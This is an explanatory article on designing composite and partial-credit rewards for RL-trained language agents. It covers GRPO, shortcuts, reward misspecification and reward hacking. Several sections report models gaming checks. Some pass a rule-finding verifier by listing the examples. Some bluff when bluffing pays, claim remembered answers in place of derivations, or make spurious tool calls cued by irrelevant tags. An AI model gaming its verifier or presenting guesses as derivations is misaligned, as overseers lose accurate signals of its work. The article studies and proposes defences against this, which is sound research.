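# Multi-component rewards for language agents trained by reinforcement learning

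## How does a reward change what a language agent does?

A language agent is a language model that takes several steps before it answers. At each step it calls a tool, such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result and chooses its next move. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or a second model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the agent's parameters makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For most search agents, the reward depends only on the final answer. A composite reward combines separately scored components, such as whether the answer is right, whether the agent's sources support it and whether the reasoning is coherent. Composite rewards predate current agents. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used a separate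 reward model for each category of error in a text, and on two text-generation tasks this worked better than a single score for overall quality.

### One question, three facts

Suppose a search agent gets the question "In which country was the director of the first film to win the Palme d'Or born?" The answer takes three facts. *Marty* was the first film to win the Palme d'Or, the top prize at the Cannes film festival, in 1955. Its director was Delbert Mann, and Mann was born in Kansas, so the answer is the United States. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes how such an agent usually works. The model reasons in writing, sends a query to a search tool, and reads the documents that come back. It repeats these steps until it has enough information to give a final answer.

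A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt, including all the reasoning, tool calls and the answer. Rollouts can be long. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, averaged 83.7 turns per rollout when repairing software. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given everything so far. Because the model draws its tokens from those probabilities, the same question produces a different rollout each time, and training uses these differences.

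An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, or on the end state the agent leaves behind, such as a program that passes its tests. Search-R1, a search agent that later papers often use as a baseline, is rewarded when its answer exactly matches the reference answer (*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, 2026). *KnowGPO* (2026) reports that most systems of this kind are still trained with a binary reward at the end of the rollout. This reward takes little compute, and a few lines of code can serve as the verifier, which is the program or model that scores outputs during training. (A verifier that is a language model is also called a judge.) Some designers replace the exact match with a word-overlap score and give it only if the output has the required format. Giving one reward component only if another is satisfied is called gating.

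### From score to update

The most common way to turn such scores into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a model that solves mathematics problems. Its predecessor, PPO, used a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate.

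Here are four invented rollouts for the Palme d'Or question. The last column shows each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout scored than its group.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | Finds the film, the director and his birthplace | United States | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong prize | Takes *Gate of Hell*, which won the festival's older Grand Prix in 1954, for the first Palme d'Or | Japan | 0 | −1 |
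| Wrong Mann | Finds *Marty* and Delbert Mann, then opens a page on the novelist Thomas Mann | Germany | 0 | −1 |
| Guess | Finds that *Marty* is an American film and stops | United States | 1 | +1 |

For a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. The update then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the two rollouts with a positive advantage, each in the context where it occurred, and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the other two. The text of the web pages it read is excluded. Two mechanisms keep a single update small. Once a token's probability has moved outside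 a narrow band around its old value, moving it further no longer improves the objective. A penalty, which some versions omit, also keeps the policy near a reference copy of itself.

The same number applies to the whole rollout. In the Wrong Mann rollout, the agent made two good searches and one bad one, and the update discourages all three alike. According to *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a distracting search in a successful rollout gets as much credit as an informative one.

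A rollout's advantage also depends on the other rollouts in its group. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73. With three right, each correct rollout would have got +0.58. For pass-or-fail rewards, a correct rollout's advantage is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ are the numbers of wrong and right rollouts in the group, so correct rollouts are reinforced more strongly when they are rare.

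### When every rollout fails

Suppose all four rollouts give the wrong country. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator in the formula is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) All four advantages are therefore 0, and so is the part of the update that depends on the reward. Hou and colleagues call this an all-fail group.

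The reward also gives no learning signal when all four answers are right, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls both cases zero-variance prompts. Training loses more in the all-fail case, because one rollout may have found two of the three facts while another never searched, and the outcome reward gives both the same score. If all four succeed, the policy can already do the task.

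How often every rollout in a group fails depends on how hard the tasks are for the policy. Hou and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-8B on 3,200 software repair tasks, sorted by difficulty. Before training, the model solved 0.5% of the 1,087 medium tasks and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 96% of the time. GRPO with an outcome reward still raised the success rates to 10.9% on medium tasks and 6.4% on hard ones. A variant that spliced short corrections from a larger model into the failed rollouts of all-fail groups reached 24.8% and 15.4%. The small model could evidently learn many tasks that it had not learned from the outcome reward alone.

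### A guess earns what a derivation earns

In the table above, the Full search and the Guess both have an advantage of +1 because they gave the same final answer. The outcome reward depends only on that answer, so rollouts in the same group that give the same answer always get the same advantage. The original GRPO objective even favors the guess. It averages over the tokens of each rollout, so at equal advantage each token of a short rollout gets more weight than each token of a long one.

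Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the probability of a right answer by its origin:

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the chance that the policy reasons its way to the answer, and $p_g$ is the chance that it reaches the answer some other way when it doesn't. If the search agent works out the birthplace in one attempt out of five, and naming the film's country is right half the time, then $p$ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and two thirds of the rollouts that GRPO reinforces are guesses. For an open-ended problem with a huge number of possible answers, $p_g$ is close to zero, so GRPO rarely reinforces guesses. $p_g$ is large for multiple-choice questions, and it can be large for search agents, since many different paths end at the same short answer.

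To fix this, Wang and colleagues give every correct rollout a push of the same fixed size, however rare success was in its group, so a lucky guess in a hard group no longer gets an outsized push. A search agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and trained this way averaged 37.8% exact matches on six question-answering benchmarks, against 36.0% for Search-R1. Within a group, the method still treats a correct guess the same as a correct derivation, as must any formula whose only input is whether the final answer was right.

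### Shortcut, misspecification, hacking

"Name the film's country" is a shortcut, a method that earns the reward in training without the ability or reasoning the designer intended. *DynaCF* (2026), following earlier work on image and text classifiers, traces shortcuts to correlations that hold in the training data but are not part of the task. Most directors come from the country where they make their films, but the same agent, asked about *Casablanca*, will answer "United States", although the film's director, Michael Curtiz, was born in Budapest. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in many-step search questions, where an agent uses a few of the clues, ignores the other constraints and still arrives at the right name.

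Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward measures and what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward more precisely as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. The designer of the search agent would rank the Full search above the Guess, but the outcome reward gives them the same score. This mismatch exists before training starts and doesn't depend on what the policy later does.

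Reward hacking happens during training, when the measured reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. If updates make the guess more common, the agent's score on its training questions can rise while its answers to questions like the *Casablanca* one get no better. Definitions vary in strictness. A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues requires performance on the true objective to drop. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the model improve its reward by exploiting shortcuts instead of solving the task.

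A misspecified reward, a shortcut and reward hacking don't always occur together. If the policy never samples the guess, GRPO can't reinforce it, and the misspecified reward does no harm for the time being. An agent may also take a shortcut on some questions while its research improves overall, in which case the shortcut isn't hacking.

### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers that try to improve the outcome reward often propose a "dense" one, meaning a reward that carries more information than pass or fail. *CM2* (2026), which trains tool-using agents using checklists, distinguishes two changes that the word covers: assignment granularity (where along the rollout the rewards fall) and criteria granularity (how many distinct qualities the designer scores).

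A reward that is dense in steps scores the rollout at several points. For example, the search agent might earn a reward after each search that finds one of the three facts. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version for mathematics in which a model scores every reasoning step, the algorithm normalizes the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward. In the Wrong Mann rollout, tokens in the third search would then receive only that search's low score, while tokens in the first would receive the sum of all three scores. Someone has to decide what counts as a step, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls a non-trivial decision, and step rewards can also make an agent worse.

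A reward that is dense in criteria combines several marks, though it may still arrive only once, at the end. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, uses a judge with a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with weights. The judge reads a software agent's whole rollout and marks seven aspects of its working process between 0 and 1. A fixed weighted average combines these marks into one number. *CM2* recommends using many criteria but giving rewards at only a few points in the rollout.

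### The composite reward

Most composite rewards are variations on a weighted sum. For a rollout $\tau$ with $K$ components,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(\tau)$$

where $r_k$ is the score on component $k$ and $w_k$ the weight the designer gives it. An outcome reward is the special case with accuracy as the only component. Three components recur in work on language agents. Accuracy is the match between the final answer and the reference. Grounding is the support that the agent's claims have in the evidence it was given or found. Consistency is agreement between parts of the agent's own output, for example between its reasoning and its answer. The last label needs care, because authors attach it to different things. The "language consistency" reward in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*,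 list beside rewards for accuracy and format, was there to stop the model from mixing languages.

This example uses weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for grounding and 0.1 for consistency, chosen only for illustration. Grounding is the share of the three needed facts for which the agent has a supporting page or, if the agent went wrong, the share of its three claims that its pages support. The four rollouts score as follows.

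| Rollout | Accuracy | Grounding | Consistency | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.44 |
| Wrong prize | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.93 |
| Wrong Mann | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.93 |
| Guess | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.42 |

The guess gets no mark for consistency because an American film can have a foreign director, so its answer does not follow from what the agent found. The guess and the derivation therefore no longer receive the same reward. But the guess still has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more probable, though less than a third as strongly. To make the guess less probable, its total reward would have to fall below the group's average, which is difficult when half the answers in the group are wrong.

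The extra components also let the agent learn from all-fail groups, but they can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the Wrong Mann rollout, with a total reward of 0.3, shares a group with three rollouts that score zero on every component. Its advantage is +1.73, so the update reinforces its wrong answer along with its two sound searches. A lone correct rollout with a total of 1.0 would receive the same advantage among those three failures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.3 and 1.0. Zhang and colleagues avoid reinforcing wrong answers in this way by rewarding evidence only when the final answer is right, but all-fail groups then provide no learning signal.

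## Why can rewarding only the right answer teach the wrong method?

Extra reward components take work to design and compute, and they can reinforce wrong answers. Adding them makes sense only if the outcome reward fails on its own, and there is a good argument that it often doesn't. Sound reasoning tends to end in right answers, so an algorithm that reinforces right answers should also reinforce sound reasoning, without anyone grading the reasoning.

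### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO. They call reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that such reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of rollouts that reason soundly. The theorem makes two assumptions:

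- $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.
- The group is large enough for its average reward to be stable, and its rewards are not all the same.

The average reward is then $\mu = p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$, and the expected advantages are

$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ for pass-or-fail rewards. Since $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, so on average each update makes sound reasoning more likely.

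The full research for the Palme d'Or question takes three searches. If each succeeds 85% of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.85³, or about 0.61. If naming the film's country is right half the time, $\beta$ is 0.5. When half the rollouts do the research and the other half guess, research has an expected advantage of +0.11 and guessing has one of −0.11. A lucky guess still gets a positive advantage, but guesses fail often enough that the updates against guessing outweigh the updates in its favor.

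Wen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained on mathematics with outcome rewards. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model eventually found as many right answers as the trained one. When they counted only right answers reached through sound reasoning, as judged by a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on two recent sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage was less clear on two easier mathematics sets and absent on a set with many physics problems.

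*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports the same kind of selection in a controlled setting. During training, the model combined basic steps into larger ones, and valid combinations became more common while spurious ones stayed rare. GRPO can produce this selection without identifying which step caused a success, because it raises the probability of whatever appears more often in a prompt's successful rollouts than in its failed ones.

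This selection can stop before it removes all flawed reasoning, though. Wen and colleagues repeated the 32B model's training and tracked its reasoning. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. The theorem's second assumption may explain why such flaws can last. Once every answer in a group is correct, GRPO has no wrong answers to compare with those reached through flawed reasoning.

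### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, both expected advantages are zero, and the outcome reward does not push the policy toward sound reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that the written reasoning seemed to matter little on many tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithms, and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of its reasoning before and after training. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and recorded how much the model's probability for its final answer changed. For sufficiency, they checked whether a second model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

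Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1 (zero would mean that cutting the reasoning made no difference), so the model's answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. On the tasks where both measures ended low, Yu and colleagues found that training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well. The measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 percentage points. Adding either measure to the reward as a second component generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same.

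*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to reach a matching conclusion. Outcome rewards can favor reasoning that tracks whether each step is valid, but only to the extent that the outcome is hard to predict from the input alone.

### When the shortcut succeeds more often

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, both signs flip, and GRPO trains the policy away from sound reasoning. This can happen because the shortcut works well or because the proper method is hard. The table shows variations on the invented example, again with half the rollouts researching and half guessing.

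| Searches needed | Research succeeds (α) | Guess succeeds (β) | Advantage of research | Advantage of guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

In the second row, four out of five directors in the training questions come from the country where they made the film. In the third row, the guess is no better than before, but the question needs six searches, each still 85% reliable. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a related result: if the starting model is poor, correct intermediate steps may lead to a correct final answer too rarely, so training can settle on a worse solution.

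The theorem's first assumption can also hold at the start of training and fail later, because $\beta$ averages over every kind of unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts do the three-search research, 20% use the guess that is right 80% of the time, and the remaining 60% are muddles that never succeed. Unsound reasoning then succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 61% for the research, so the assumption holds. But the guess has an expected advantage of +1.15 and the research only +0.74, so both replace the muddles, but the guess spreads faster. Once the muddles are gone, the guess is the only unsound method left, $\beta$ has risen to 0.8, and the research starts to become less common. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but they acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a model's existing biases happen to produce right answers, and that training may then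 reinforce those biases.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the flip directly by setting the rewards. In their main task, a 3-billion-parameter model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. If it answers "derivable", it earns at least a fixed reward $b$, even without a valid proof. If it answers "underivable", it must list everything that does follow, and it earns $r$ only if a checker accepts the list. When the goal is underivable, the first answer is a bluff that is always rewarded, while the second is an honest attempt that earns $r$ with probability $p$. A simple comparison of average rewards predicts that honesty survives when $pr/b$ is greater than 1.

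They ran this comparison in seven conditions, which also included finding bugs in Python programs and abstaining on school mathematics. They defined collapse as honest answers in at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, while runs well below it generally did. Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty on the easier logic task fell in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because practice had raised $p$ from 0.77 to about 0.87. In four control runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random, at the model's original success rate, so all four collapsed because getting better brought no extra reward.

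Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and dividing by it would move the threshold. Raising the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled about half of all correct programs as buggy.

### A list that passes for a rule

Bottman and Oblomkov put the bluff into the reward on purpose, whereas Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models exploiting a gap in an ordinary verifier. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to state a minimal logical rule that fits all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many equivalent ways, the verifier applies the model's output to the given trains and checks the resulting labels,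 rather than comparing the text with a reference.

A plain list of the eastbound trains passes this check. On one task, GPT-5-mini stated that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on up to train 9. GPT-5 produced a disguised version, in which a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, each identified by its individual name. It has the form of a rule, but it still just lists the examples and would be useless for a new train.

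To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues made an equivalent version of each task by renaming every train and car and leaving the colors and other attributes unchanged. Then they applied the model's original output to the renamed task. The red-car rule still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one. The test uses only the output, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

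Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Real rules found, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
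| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Three Ministral-3 models, four GPT-4-series models, GPT-5 chat | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder tasks, as expected from the third row of the search example. Finding a real rule gets harder as tasks grow more complex, but a list of the labels still passes. Shortcuts also became more common when GPT-5-mini was given more computation for reasoning. On the hardest tier, the original verifier would have passed about 77% of GPT-5-nano's outputs but only about 50% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 found far more real rules.

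Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. None of the models in the last row took a shortcut, and by their classification none had this training. But two of the three OLMo models had this training and took no shortcuts, and the classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption, because the company hasn't published its methods. The most informative comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, which took no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which took 13. They had the same setup, except that OLMo-3.1 32B had a longer period of reinforcement learning.

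Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy got its reward from the original verifier, and the other from a stricter verifier that applied the output to the renamed task. The researchers also tracked the reward that the stricter verifier would have given the first copy. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off. By the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10, which is reward hacking in the full sense. In the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of task and one small model, but the verifier was the only difference between the two training runs.

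### A tag that triggers a search

A policy can also learn a bad habit when the verifier judges every answer correctly. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy learned to call a web search because of an irrelevant tag in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. In each run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and to none of the mathematics problems. The cue was either a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues carried any information about whether a question needed a search.

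After training, the agent attempted mathematics problems with and without the cue, and the difference in how often it searched measures the cue's effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the web-index tag raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points, from 0.9% to 40.1%. The "REFERENCE" tag raised it by 20.1 points and the answer instruction by 9.5. On DeepMath, the source of the training problems, the increases were 19.9 points for the web-index tag, 7.7 for the "REFERENCE" tag and 21.7 for the answer instruction. Agents trained without cues showed differences of less than two points. An agent can make a pointless search, ignore the results and still get the answer right, so a reward for the final answer doesn't reliably discourage pointless searches.

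Yang and colleagues then varied how closely the answer instruction went with search in the training data.

| Cued training examples paired with search | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and gone at 70%, but the exact cutoff is uncertain because Yang and colleagues measured it for one cue, with 30 training steps and one run per setting. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why a strong correlation matters. If a shortcut feature already accounts for the training reward and is much easier to learn than the feature the designer cares about, the model can learn to rely on the shortcut instead.

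When Yang and colleagues put code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the mathematics problems, the agent did not learn to call Python on factual questions. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers infer that correlation between a cue and a tool is not enough for the agent to link them; it must first learn to use the tool well.

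They also swapped the cues to test whether their meaning mattered. Code-related cues on the factual questions raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points, far less than the search-related cues had. Search-related cues on the mathematics problems produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. So the cue's meaning clearly matters when the agent has learned the tool. The evidence that competence matters is weaker, because in every run the agent had learned search well and Python poorly, and something else about search could explain the difference.

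To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues added a reward component for tool necessity. GPT-5 Nano judged from the question, the type of tool and the tool's input whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, so two of them canceled the reward of 1 for a right answer. Necessary calls added nothing, so that the agent wouldn't be rewarded for calling tools as often as possible. With this component, the effect of every cue fell to between 0 and 0.3 points.

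On problems with the cue, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 10.2 points compared with the agents that had learned the shortcut. On problems without it, accuracy mostly held or improved, though in one case it fell by 4.2 points, from 93.4% to 89.2% on GSM8K. Compared with agents that had never seen a cue in training, the largest loss was 3.8 points. These losses are small and uneven, and some may be due to chance because each result comes from a single run. All these figures come from mathematics problems, which an agent can do well on without ever searching, so they don't establish that the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

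### How often right answers come from shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in the solutions of finished models. They count a solution as hacked if it reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or recall. In one example, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the physics, wrote that it remembered the answer to be a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

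A panel of up to three language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The two harder groups contained 3,528 solutions from eleven models in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Among answers marked correct, GPT-4.1 had the highest flagged share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

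These rates depend on a difficult judgment. Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks that the experts confirmed, which is why Ren and colleagues call the rates lower bounds. It also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean, in a sample chosen to include many suspicious cases.

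The definition is open to dispute. In one of the paper's main examples, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product are provably the answer, and many mathematicians would accept the solution.

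An experiment with prompts gives the clearest sign that shortcuts inflate scores. Ren and colleagues told three models to derive their answers and let them decline when they couldn't. Under the strictest instructions, the hack rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

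For most of the eleven models in the audit, solutions with sound reasoning were right more often than hacked ones. GPT-4.1's hacked solutions were right 7% of the time, about half as often as its clean ones. But for Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, hacked solutions were right slightly more often than clean ones, by less than a percentage point going by the published rates. Outcome rewards would do little to discourage these two models' shortcuts. The comparison is rough, because models may take shortcuts on different problems from those they solve properly, while GRPO compares attempts at the same problem.

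Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned these habits from reinforcement learning on final answers, since guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up. They call this a conjecture and propose a controlled training experiment to test it. Their comparison of successive model versions is inconclusive. Hack rates fell with each version in the GPT and Gemini families, but in the Claude Opus family they fell until version 4.7 and then rose from 20.4% to 35.2% in version 4.8.

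### Three causes, three repairs

The designer wanted a rule, but the verifier was too lenient, so the model earned the reward by listing trains instead. More varied training tasks would not have helped, because a list passes the original check on any set of labelled trains. A stricter verifier removed the problem.

The needless searches came from training data in which a cue predicted what would work. Checking the final answers more strictly would not reduce these searches, because the answers were right. Weakening the correlation or judging each tool call helped. Guessing that a director comes from the film's country is the same kind of problem. So is the tendency of search agents to stop checking some of a question's constraints because a few clues are usually enough.

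A flawed attempt can reach the right answer by luck, even without a weak verifier or a misleading cue. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, measured how often this happens while training Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. In one case, the model reached the correct count of four horses in a picture by missing one and inventing another behind a fence. About 20,600 of some 230,000 rollouts, or 8.9%, combined a right answer with reasoning that two larger models rejected. People checked 1,000 such cases and found real errors in 95.8% of them.

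If sound reasoning succeeds more often, GRPO discourages lucky methods on average, though it still reinforces each lucky rollout. Designers can also use a judge to filter out right answers with weak reasoning, if the judge can recognize them. When Lu and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter judge only the correct final answer for comparison, it rejected 50% of the flawed rollouts. It rejected 82% when given a full reference solution, but the test favored this setup because a judge with the full solution had helped select the cases.

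## What does splitting the accuracy score into parts change?

An outcome reward gives every wrong answer the same score, however close it is to correct. With partial credit, a designer divides accuracy into parts that a program can check separately, so wrong answers can get different scores.

### One nearly correct call, scored two ways

Tool calls are easy to divide because they have a fixed structure: a tool name, parameter names and a value for each parameter. Suppose a user wants a train ticket from Lyon to Paris on 12 May. The right call is `book_train(from="Lyon", to="Paris", date="12 May")`. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compare the model's calls with reference calls in three ways:

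- $r_{\text{name}}$ is the number of tool names that the two sets of calls share, divided by the number that occur in either.
- $r_{\text{param}}$ is the same ratio for parameter names, added up over the reference calls.
- $r_{\text{value}}$ is the number of parameters whose value matches exactly.

The correctness score is

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

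where $S_{\max}$, the highest possible sum, is one plus the number of reference calls plus the number of their parameters. The score runs from −3 to 3, and correctly formatted output earns one more point. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) still uses the same formula.

For the train ticket, $S_{\max}$ is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The table compares the score with an all-or-nothing version on the same scale.

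| The model's call | All or nothing | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 |
| `book_train`, but for 13 May | −3 | 1.8 |
| `book_train` without a date | −3 | 1.4 |
| `book_flight` with the right cities and date | −3 | 1.8 |
| `book_hotel(city="Paris")` | −3 | −3 |

If the four wrong calls form a GRPO group, the all-or-nothing score gives each an advantage of zero. With partial credit, the advantages are +0.64 for the wrong date, +0.44 for the missing date, +0.64 for the flight and −1.73 for the hotel. The model can now learn from the group, but the update encourages booking a flight as strongly as booking a train for the wrong day.

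*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with gating. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all its parameter names are also right, and another 0.3 if all the values are right as well. The flight call now earns nothing, and its advantage in the same group drops from +0.64 to −0.93.

### Does partial credit train better models?

Qian and colleagues trained three small models with each kind of score and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Each cell lists the accuracy with the all-or-nothing score first and with partial credit second.

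| Model | Overall | Correct calls, offline tests | Declining when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7% → 46.2% | 76.4% → 78.0% | 12.2% → 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.4% → 53.0% | 79.5% → 81.6% | 77.8% → 84.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.0% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 74.4% | 61.9% → 62.2% |

Partial credit helped every model overall, but in different ways. The Llama model got much better at writing tool calls. The smallest Qwen model barely improved at this and gained mostly by not calling irrelevant tools, a skill that the parts of the score don't measure directly.

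*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), by contrast, found that an all-or-nothing reward worked better than partial credit for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to less reward hacking, since a model trained with partial credit may learn to produce only correct formatting and partial matches. The partial-credit version gave 0.2 for correctly formatted reasoning and 0.2 for the right tool name, even when the call as a whole was wrong. It gave no partial credit for parameters, so a wrong call could earn credit only for its easier parts.

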